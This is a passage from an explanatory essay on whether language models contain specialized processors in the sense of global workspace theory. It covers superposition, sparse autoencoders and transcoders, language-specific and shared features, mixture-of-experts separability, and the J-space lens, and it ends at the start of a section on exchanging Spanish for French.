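These experts are also made of new neurons, up to 49 times as many as the original layer has, trained to match the layer's overall behaviour. They are therefore not latent experts in the sense of groups of the layer's own neurons. The experiment shows that a sparse mixture can approximate what the layer does on ordinary text, but it does not identify any part of the layer that corresponds to a particular expert. Two experts in the mixture could represent two features that the original layer processes with the same neurons.

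## How distributed features can look like specialized parts

A model with no specialized parts could still show selective units, harmful ablations and even double dissociations. On this account, a dense model stores many features as overlapping directions over the same units, and a selective unit just happens to contribute more to some features than to others. A localizer would still pick out that unit, and ablating it would still harm the tasks that depend most on those features.

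### Superposition

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a model can store far more features than it has units. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

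Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when this price is worth paying. Each network had to squeeze a list x of feature values into a smaller number of hidden units h, and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on how often each was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

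Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere mostly when they occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example in which one unit stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A positive value means feature 1 and a negative value means feature 2. The unit fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, the unit fails on one input in 10,000, whereas a unit that stored only feature 1 would miss feature 2 on one input in 100.

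Elhage and colleagues left open how far their results apply to real networks. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of this mixing comes from superposition. Features at right angles can also produce mixed units, as in the earlier example of "the text is French" and "the text is a question".

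### Three features in two units

A small example shows how a double dissociation can arise from overlapping features. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input that contains only B sets unit 1 to −0.5 and unit 2 to 0.87. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies these two values by the feature's own coordinates, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. For this input the readings are

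A: (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, which becomes 0

B: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1

C: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × 0.87) = −0.5, which becomes 0

The readings are exact whenever one feature is present on its own. (If all three are present equally, they add up to (0, 0), and the next layer sees nothing.)

A localizer that compares magnitudes would find two specialized units here. Unit 1 has a magnitude of 1 for A and 0.5 for B and C, so it looks selective for A. Unit 2 looks selective for B and C because its magnitude is 0.87 for both and 0 for A.

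Ablation seems to confirm this. Zeroing unit 1 turns A into (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, while B and C become (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The next layer can still identify both, with a reading of 0.75 instead of 1. Zeroing unit 2 leaves A unchanged but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0). So zeroing unit 1 prevents the next layer from detecting A but not from telling B and C apart, and zeroing unit 2 does the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation, even though the three features share two units and the layer has no separate processors.

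The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotate the three directions by 45 degrees, and rotate the next layer's readout to match. The intact network behaves exactly as before, but now A = (0.71, 0.71), B = (−0.97, 0.26) and C = (0.26, −0.97). The feature with the highest reading after each ablation is:

| Feature present | Original axes, unit 1 zeroed | Original axes, unit 2 zeroed | Rotated axes, unit 1 zeroed | Rotated axes, unit 2 zeroed |
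|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | A | A | A |
| B | B | B and C tie | A | B |
| C | C | B and C tie | C | A |

With the original axes, B and C fail together, as if they shared a processor. With the rotated axes, B and C dissociate, and A keeps half its strength after either ablation. An experimenter would reach opposite conclusions about B and C from two networks that compute the same thing. The angles between the features are the same in both networks, which is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions rather than units.

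Feed-forward neurons are less open to this objection than the localizer's units, because the activation function σ fixes their axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but they often don't.

The example also exaggerates how much a single unit can matter. In a layer of 4,096 units, a feature that points in a random direction has only about 8% of its squared length in the 41 units where its coordinates are largest, so zeroing that 1% of the layer would weaken the feature's reading by about 8%. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut average scores by 12 points when they zeroed 0.125% of all units, so evenly spread features can't be the whole explanation. Either some features are concentrated in a few units, or the damage comes from outliers, or small losses add up over many layers.

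### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a method for finding them. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network with one very wide hidden layer. From a vector x recorded in the language model, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the activity in z, so only a few entries of z are active for any one x. The autoencoder describes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the columns of D. The same kind of structure lets a mixture of experts imitate a dense layer. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

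An autoencoder always returns a list of directions, just as the top-1% rule always returns a language network. Shi and colleagues review tests that give reasons to doubt that these are the directions the model uses. In one test, the data came from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder reproduced about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, although a third type recovered nearly all of them. In another test, autoencoders with directions frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

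Other errors make features look narrower than they are. In splitting, an autoencoder divides one true feature into several narrower ones. This can improve its score on its training objective. On data with only two true features, an autoencoder with 1,000 features can score better than the best one with two. In absorption, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one represents the same information. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had a feature for words that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short" because a feature for that word also represented its first letter. A feature that appears specific to French could likewise be a fragment of something broader.

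Autoencoders do detect real structure. When researchers applied them to a transformer trained on chess moves, the best ones scored 0.48 on a test of how well their features matched properties of the board. Autoencoders applied to a transformer with random weights scored 0.11. Classifiers trained separately for each property scored 0.98, so the information was in the chess transformer and the autoencoders missed much of it.

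### Features for one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) took an entropy score used to find language-specific neurons and applied it to autoencoder features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. Their autoencoders had about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. To count as specific to one of 15 languages, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Only 540 features passed, an average of 36 per language.

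These features behaved much like the neurons. Most were in the middle and late layers. Suppressing them made the model worse at predicting text in their own language, with relatively little effect on other languages, and activating them could shift the output into their language. Because experiments on neurons and features give such similar results, being able to steer a model with selected neurons is weak evidence that those neurons form a separate part of the model.

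Some of the features also cover less than a whole language. Automated descriptions of two English features in the last layer mention conversational fragments and filler words for one, and the numbers, dates and proper nouns of formal writing for the other. Both features are specific to English among the languages tested, but neither seems to represent English in general.

Verma and colleagues found no sign that an autoencoder separates an abstract "Hindi" feature from features for the Devanagari script, as it might if Hindi-specific neurons mixed the two. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neurons selected for original and for romanized text rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while for autoencoder features it stayed low in every layer. Shuffling the words also changed the selected features more than the selected neurons in several languages written in Latin letters. If anything, the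 features are more closely tied to the surface of the text than the neurons are, though feature splitting may contribute to this.

### Features shared across languages

In a summary of its research, Anthropic asks whether Claude has separate systems for separate languages, with a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or whether they share some core.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of the feed-forward layers from the vector it receives, rather than reconstructing that vector as an autoencoder does. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

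The team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They had sorted the features behind the answers into groups by meaning, and of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then changed one ingredient of the computation at a time:

| Features replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| "Antonym" with "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
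| "Small" with "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Early features for the prompt's language with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The replacements for the first two experiments came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. The operation, the word and the language can therefore each change without changing the other two. This kind of dissociation among features does not require the features to use separate neurons.

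The result has limits. The synonym features had to be made six times as active as they are on an ordinary synonym prompt, which may have pushed the model outside its normal range. Only ten of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages. The team says its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tries, and the published examples are among the successes. English also has a special status, since the shared features for "large" often act more directly on the English word than on its translations.

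In a broader comparison of translated paragraphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that features in the middle layers were the most widely shared and those at both ends were the most language-specific. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the predominance of English in training data explains this sharing. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on four languages without English. In all of these models, including the one trained without English, sharing rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

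Harrasse and colleagues also found a small set of frequently active features in the last layers that help select the output language. The team could suppress one language and substitute another by changing these features. Features like these may explain much of the apparent specialization of the late language-specific neurons, while the model finds an answer mostly by using features that are not specific to any one language.

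### Lobes of related features

Features can be organized even if single units are not. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that tend to be active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, ran the model on 50,000 documents, and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Several measures of co-occurrence gave similar groups, and the best match to the geometry came from the phi coefficient:

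φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁·m₀·m·₁m·₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The terms under the root are the total numbers of blocks in which each feature is active or inactive. Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If both are active in four blocks, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. If both are active in 15, φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / 1,600 = 0.69.

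A clustering algorithm then grouped the features by these values, without using their directions. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster largely split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

Clusters based only on the features' directions matched the lobes better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how sharply the lobes are divided, because with 16,000 features even a modest match between lobes and directions would be many standard deviations from chance.

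The tests show that a feature's direction carries information about its lobe, but the lobes can still overlap on every unit. They would be modules in a strong sense if each lobe's directions lay in a subspace orthogonal to the other lobes, because one could then rotate the residual stream so that every lobe had its own units. The lobes are groups of features that occur in the same documents, and two features that are both active in a physics paper may not contribute to a common task.

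Li and colleagues wonder whether the single feature is the right level of description. Neuroscientists can study neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions, and it isn't obvious in advance which will be most useful. The same may be true of features.

### Mixed responses in specialized brain areas

A defender of specialization can reply that mixed units are normal in the brain too. Shi and colleagues discuss recordings in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task variables. This mixing makes it easier for a simple readout to distinguish many situations. Mixed responses of this kind differ from superposition in important ways, but they show that a brain region can do specialized work without a separate neuron for each thing it represents.

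The brain's language network is another example. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B to predict the brain responses of eight people listening to 200 sentences. For voxels with known preferences, such as for abstract or concrete sentences, the regression chose about 18 features per voxel on average. Features that recurred in many voxels included those for people, scenery, emotions and questions. A common set of features predicted responses in all regions of the language network.

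The network's parts have mixed responses, and the same mixture recurs across the network. The parallel with brain imaging is loose, because a voxel would look mixed even if each of its many neurons responded to only one thing. Units that mix nouns with verbs could still all belong to a language processor. Mixing grammar with arithmetic would be a more serious problem, because it would make two processors harder to tell apart.

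### Representing and processing

The other reply is that features and processors are different kinds of things, so they don't compete as explanations. A feature represents information, such as "the subject is plural", while a processor performs an operation, such as using that information to choose "are" over "is". Even a complete list of a model's features would not explain how the model computes one feature from others. Lindsey and colleagues similarly compare features to cells and say that one also needs to know how features interact.

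Transcoders capture part of this because they model what feed-forward layers compute, but they treat the attention patterns as fixed. In the experiment with opposites, the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work by changing the attention patterns, so the method could not trace it.

A feature's label is also a poor guide to what the feature does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same autoencoder feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. If a feature had one fixed effect, the changes would all point in the same direction, but they rarely did.

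*Value-like* features, which are tied to stable facts such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects that often fell within a few directions. *Pointer-like* features are tied to an operation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that came next. Removing one usually had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the right output depends on the word being copied. Pointer-like features are closer to processing than a feature for Paris is, but the rest of the network still determines their effects.

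Computations can share neurons as well, so the distinction between representing and processing doesn't establish that there are separate processors. Suppose a layer has to work out, for every pair of features, whether both are present. It could use one neuron per pair, but Shi and colleagues describe a construction in which each neuron receives input from a random set of features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To check a particular pair, one averages the activations of the neurons connected to both features. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the errors stay small if few features are present at once. Each neuron therefore helps check many pairs instead of being dedicated to one.

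Sharing saves less space in computation than in storage. If only a few of *d* such results are true at once, storing which ones are true takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *d*. But a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about √(*d* log *d*) if it can be set to compute any list of *d* pairs, in any order. For a million pairs, ignoring constants, that is roughly 20 dimensions for storage and 4,500 neurons for computation.

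Training can also produce shared computation, at least on a small scale. In one experiment, a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. When trained with an error measure that penalized large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100, though somewhat imprecisely. It used five to seven neurons for each feature and used each neuron for ten to twelve features.

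## What makes a specialized group a separate processor

A group of neurons can respond mainly to French, and the model can fail at French without them, even though the same neurons also do other work. Baars's processors are specialized, but they also work largely by themselves, and many can run at once. The theory's proponents differ on how much independence this requires, so whether anything in a dense model qualifies depends on whose wording is used.

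### Strict and lenient readings

Butlin and colleagues' 2023 report, which they updated in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, uses theories of consciousness to derive indicators to check for in AI systems. The first indicator for global workspace theory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote it, is "multiple specialized systems capable of operating in parallel". This condition is lenient, since two groups of neurons with different specialities in the same feed-forward layer could meet it just because all the neurons in the layer compute at the same time. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about as lenient, allowing that a system might count as modular if its functional specialization is very pronounced.

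In the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin and three other researchers use a more demanding version, which requires modules to be "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". A latent expert in one feed-forward layer would probably fail, because none of its neurons can use another's result. The two lone neurons in Albantakis's toy network would also fail. A group that spans several layers could pass. Butlin and his coauthors suspect that language models consist of many circuits rather than modules, with some circuits far more sophisticated and integrated than others. They don't see this as a serious problem, because they think the modular picture may be idealized even for the brain.

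Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe modules as "relatively autonomous" and give each its own kind of task. They apply this description to Smallville, a simulated town in which a program built around a language model controls each character. The program keeps a character's perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans in one memory file, so they doubt that the program has parallel modules. They propose a redesign with one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, each with its own store and task. They accept these as modules even though all three could use the same language model for processing.

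They would therefore accept modules that share every weight. But they might still reject the groups inside a dense model, because the groups have no stores of their own and share one residual stream, which resembles the single memory file.

Dehaene and Naccache set a stricter standard, describing "specialized, largely independent modular processors" that rest on "encapsulated" circuits, which have little access to outside information. To meet it, a group in a dense model would have to do most of its work without input from the rest of the model. Dehaene and Naccache think training gives Claude such modules, but Anthropic's researchers say their paper provides no evidence of "clearly encapsulated modules" outside the J-space.

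Two other definitions are stricter still. The AI researchers Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote, require each module to have "its own high-level latent space". Groups that share a residual stream don't have one. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules as both localized and encapsulated.

Here, a specialized group counts as a processor in the *lenient* sense if it can operate in parallel with other groups. It counts as one in the *strict* sense if it also does its job largely without them and takes in only a limited part of what the rest of the system represents. Researchers can test which sense applies by removing the rest of the model, giving two groups work at the same time, and tracing what each group takes in and passes on.

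### Removing the rest of the model

The circuits for grammar tasks were sufficient only in a weak sense, because the rest of the model stayed in place and supplied uninformative values. A stronger test is to remove the rest of the model entirely. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model to pass this test.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which always runs. An ordinary router selects the other experts for each token separately. EMO's router first averages its probabilities over a whole document and pools the highest-scoring experts, then selects each token's experts from that pool. Suppose the averages for four experts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool holds two. Only the first two experts are available, even for a token for which the third scores highest. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so this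 encourages experts to specialize by subject without subject labels.

Wang and colleagues varied the pool's size at random during training, so that the model would not depend on one size. They also had to change the usual penalty for using experts unevenly. When the penalty is computed over only a few documents, it pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts, so they computed it over many documents.

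After EMO was trained on a trillion tokens, researchers used a few examples from each subject to choose which experts to keep for that subject, and discarded the rest. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores on tests of school and university subjects by about one percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about three. A standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10 and 15 points under the same cuts. The standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU, a four-choice test, so losing 15 points would leave it close to the 25% expected from guessing. EMO's accuracy also fell quickly to chance when the remaining experts were chosen at random, so the result depends on which experts remain.

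The standard model has clear borders between experts, but its experts tend to specialize in word types such as prepositions or definite articles. Text on any subject contains these words, so it needs most of the experts. EMO's routing instead follows topics such as health or US politics. Borders between parts therefore make them independent only if the work is also divided in a suitable way.

EMO's experts can also be modified separately. Wang and colleagues trained a subset of 32 experts further by itself and then put it back into the full model. The whole model improved, though less than the subset had on its own.

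Still, a subset of experts is not a complete processor for its subject. Wang and colleagues removed only feed-forward experts, and every subset kept the attention heads and the expert that always runs. Different subjects can also share experts. On the strict reading, EMO has largely separable bodies of knowledge and skill that depend on shared components.

Ordinary dense models do worse than EMO when parts of them are skipped, even under easier conditions. Llama 3 8B lost 12 points when ExpertWeaver skipped a quarter of its feed-forward neurons in groups, although the router could choose different groups for every token. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce parts as separable as EMO's.

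Failing the removal test is not conclusive, however. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that a part that has always received input from its neighbours, and never done its subtask alone, will probably fail without them unless it is retrained. But retraining can make the test too easy. In their small networks, retraining the connections from a part to the output gave excellent results even when the part's internal weights were random, because its activity still contained so much of the original image. They had to put a bottleneck of five neurons before the output to measure what the part itself had computed. EMO's subsets avoid this problem because they work without retraining.

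### Giving two groups work at once

The language localizer can select units after any block, and a unit after block 20 depends on what earlier blocks wrote, so the selected units work partly in sequence. They can still count as one processor, because Baars let a processor contain several stages. But two groups can run in parallel on the same token only if they occupy some of the same blocks. The early neurons that convert French into a shared representation and the late neurons that convert that representation back into French are successive stages of one process.

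Groups in the same block still add their results to the same residual stream. Suppose group A writes a vector **a**, group B writes **b**, and a later neuron measures A's result along a direction **r** of length 1. Before rescaling, B adds **r**·**b** to that measurement, which is zero only if **b** is at right angles to **r**.

Even then, B can disturb A through the rescaling before each layer. If **b** makes the whole stream 25% longer, A's rescaled signal shrinks by a fifth, even though B has written nothing in A's direction.

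Some interference is therefore unavoidable in a transformer, including one with separate experts. What matters is whether it changes the model's answers. One could measure

interference = (score on task A when B is idle) − (score on task A when B is busy)

and compare it with the effect of an equally difficult text that makes no demands on B. Both tasks should also be automatic ones. Dehaene and Naccache regard interference between two simultaneous tasks as the signature of the *workspace's* limited capacity in humans, so two completely separate processors could appear to interfere if both tasks needed the workspace.

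The ablation studies described earlier switched groups off, which doesn't show whether two intact groups can work at the same time. The experiment on the opposite of "small" comes closer, because Lindsey and colleagues could change the operation, the word or the language without changing the other two. But they did this by changing features, and different features may share neurons.

### What goes in and what comes out

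*Allocating structure to function* quotes the evolutionary psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who define modules as specialized mechanisms with "formally definable informational inputs". For example, a system that estimates the number of objects accepts only representations that something else has already divided into objects.

Inputs and outputs are easy to define for a group of feed-forward neurons. In the simple form of the layer, each neuron reads one direction of the residual stream, wᵢ, and writes to one, vᵢ. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, a group of 32 neurons reads at most 32 directions and writes to at most 32, while a group of 4,096 or more could read the whole stream. A group can directly influence a later group to the extent that its output directions overlap with the later group's input directions.

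A group that reads few directions isn't necessarily encapsulated. A neuron might read a single number that represents whether the subject is plural, but earlier blocks may have used the entire sentence to compute that number. The experiment with "They all rose" suggests a better test, which is to keep the word the same, change its grammatical context, and check whether the group's activity changes. An encapsulated group for word meanings would respond to "rose" in the same way whether the word was a verb or a noun.

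Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that restricting communication between two parts of a network is not enough to make them specialize. They built networks with two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. An efficient solution is for each module to recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

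The neurons within a module were fully connected, and the researchers varied the share *p* of possible connections between modules. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear:

| Share of connections between modules | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
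| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 50% | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 11% | about 69 | 0.40 |
| 1% | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, including how well another network could identify each digit from one module's activity, and all three gave similar results. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, a level most researchers would call very modular, and it rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. Modules that could send more than the one bit needed generally did so, and each ended up representing both digits.

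The modules specialized more when each received a separate image. When both received both images, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits. Specialization also declined when the two digits tended to be equal. A dense language model resembles the cases with less specialization, since all its groups read the same stream and the model has neurons to spare. These results come from tiny networks trained on one artificial task, so we can't use them to predict what happens in a language model. They do show that sparse connections between two parts are poor evidence of a division of labour, in a model or in a brain.

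### Regions with a location

Topo-Omni, the model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, gives functions a location. Its builders started with a version of Qwen that accepts text, images and sound, and assigned the units of all its layers to positions on one simulated sheet of cortex. They then trained it further to minimize

L = L_task + α L_spatial

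The first term keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. The second, weighted by the constant α, penalizes a mismatch between how close two units are on the sheet and how strongly their activities correlate, so units that respond alike end up close together. The training uses no brain recordings or labelled categories.

The brain localizers then found spatially distinct regions for language, difficult reasoning and thinking about minds. The reasoning region's selectivity was 0.54 standard deviations, well below the language region's but above the social region's. Although the social region appears on the map, its responses to its two conditions overlap almost completely. The reasoning localizer also compared arithmetic with the same questions about beliefs and photographs that the social localizer used, which would tend to make the two localizers select different regions.

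The builders tested some visual regions more directly. When they suppressed the 10% most face-selective units in the vision encoder, the part that processes images, the model could barely identify faces, but it still identified bodies, scenes and objects mostly as before. Suppressing the regions for those other categories left face identification almost intact. The only evidence that the language, reasoning and social regions are separate processors is their selectivity and position.

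Location also seems to have had little effect on the responses. A version of the model trained without the spatial term matched the human response profiles for visual categories about equally well. The spatial training mainly made regions easier to find and target. The model's separate encoders for images and sound come closer to being strictly separate processors, because each has its own layers and kind of input, but engineers designed those encoders before the spatial training. The three cognitive regions all lie in the language module and share its residual stream.

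### Reordering the neurons of a dense model

Suppose MoEfication divides a dense layer of 16,384 neurons into 16 latent experts. One then reorders the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ so that the first expert occupies positions 1 to 1,024, the second the next 1,024, and so on. This only changes the order in which the layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so the model behaves exactly as before. The reordered layer looks like a mixture of experts without a router.

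Reordering the neurons so that each scattered group forms a block would not change the result of any test of separateness, so if the blocks are processors, the scattered groups were too. Requiring processors to be localized therefore can't sensibly refer to positions in a weight matrix. Location matters in the brain because long connections take more material and energy, and because a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue together. A closer equivalent in a model would be that one can list the neurons that perform a function, and that few others contribute to it.

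Even this may be too strict. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for blocks of coordinates that each served a different function. They did this in three ways: by reordering the neurons, by rotating the whole activation space, and by applying a more general linear transformation that can also stretch it.

The researchers first tried this on small recurrent networks that had learned several tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They zeroed each block in turn and scored the double dissociation with an index that also accounted for collateral damage. With one activation function, the individual neurons were already specialized, and the index was 0.59. With another, the best reordering reached only 0.08, but a rotation reached 0.37 and the general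 transformation 0.47. In that network, the two tasks depended on different directions, though almost every neuron took part in both.

Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in language models and tested the result by searching for similar sentences. In one small model, after reordering, searches using the meaning block still returned sentences with the same grammatical template 67% as often as searches using the syntax block. After a rotation, they did so only 15% as often. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but ablations like those in the recurrent networks would be needed to show that the model processes them separately.

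Whether a set of directions can be a processor depends on whether isolating it means removing all other activity or all other neurons. One can remove the activity outside those directions, but not the other neurons, because each direction is a combination of nearly all of them. The set therefore couldn't run on its own hardware, as a latent expert in principle could. This distinction hardly matters for the coordinates of the residual stream, since one can rotate them without changing the model's outputs.

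### One part with two functions

Suppose that a group of neurons matters equally for subject-verb agreement and for arithmetic. Ablating the group would always harm both, so it can't be two processors that one could damage separately. It might be one processor with a more general function, such as finding an earlier item and copying it. If so, the group should also matter for unrelated tasks that involve copying, and it should not matter for grammar or arithmetic tasks that don't involve copying.

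The neurons might instead do two unrelated jobs, as in the networks that compute many results with shared neurons. Arthur Juliani and colleagues, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite, would allow for this because they think activity across the brain determines what counts as a module at any given time. Béna and Goodman observed something similar when they showed the two digits at different times. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialized in it. When the second appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and then this specialization faded as the modules communicated.

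One group of neurons can do two jobs in parallel if the jobs arise at different tokens in a prompt. A feed-forward layer uses the same weights at every token but computes separate activations for each. While the model reads a prompt, the same neurons can therefore help with agreement at one word and arithmetic at another, without the two jobs interfering within that layer. At a single token, the neurons have only one set of activations, which both jobs have to share. On the strict reading, these neurons are at most one processor, but on the lenient reading one could count two processors that use the same neurons, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's three modules can use the same language model.

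## What runs outside a language model's workspace

Baars calls a process unconscious only if people cannot report it even under the best conditions. By this standard, a group of neurons that handles French is an unconscious processor only if the model can report some of what it represents but cannot report the group's work, so working unseen is not enough.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a divide in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They searched for representations that the model is poised to put into words, then tested whether it also reasons with them. (Anthropic does not disclose whether Claude is a dense model, so the results may not carry over to dense models in every detail.)

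### The Jacobian lens

After the last block, a model multiplies the residual vector by a matrix W_U, which has one row per token, to score every possible next token. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U to the vector in the middle of the model and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works fairly well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where a concept may have a different direction than it does at the end.

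The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of direction. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual vector after layer ℓ at token position t. A small change to this vector alters the final residual vector at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each final coordinate changes with each coordinate of h(ℓ, t). For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over all pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts:

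J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h from that layer, they computed

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and a middle layer represents "spider" as h = (3, 0). Later layers move this information to the second coordinate, so Jh = (0, 3). If W_U scores "window" by the first coordinate and "spider" by the second, the logit lens gives "window" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens gives "window" 0 and "spider" 3.

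Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect a concept long before the model writes the word for it. Averaging over many prompts also removes effects that a direction has in only one context, leaving its general tendency to make the model produce a certain token, now or later. Each token has one such direction per layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector.

### The J-space

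A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reach practically any point in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. This set is not a subspace, because adding two members, each built from 25 different tokens, generally gives a vector that requires 50 and so falls outside the set.

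An algorithm finds the J-space part of an activation by searching for the few J-lens vectors that together best approximate the activation. From a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output, about 25 vectors typically do better than random directions. They explain at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions. Most features that sparse autoencoders find lie outside the J-space, and these mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

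The lens gives almost no interpretable results in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails to read them.

The J-space part of a representation affects what a model reports far more than its size suggests. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had separately recorded how the model represents each concept, and split each representation into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the J-space parts of two concepts, the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainders instead, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials, and in none when they also held the relevant J-space values fixed.

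The model also uses the J-space for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. "Spider" appears in the lens's readings in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the predicted answer to 70% of two-step questions. The J-space is therefore a reasonable candidate for what the model can access, meaning what is available to it for report and reasoning.

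### Exchanging Spanish for French

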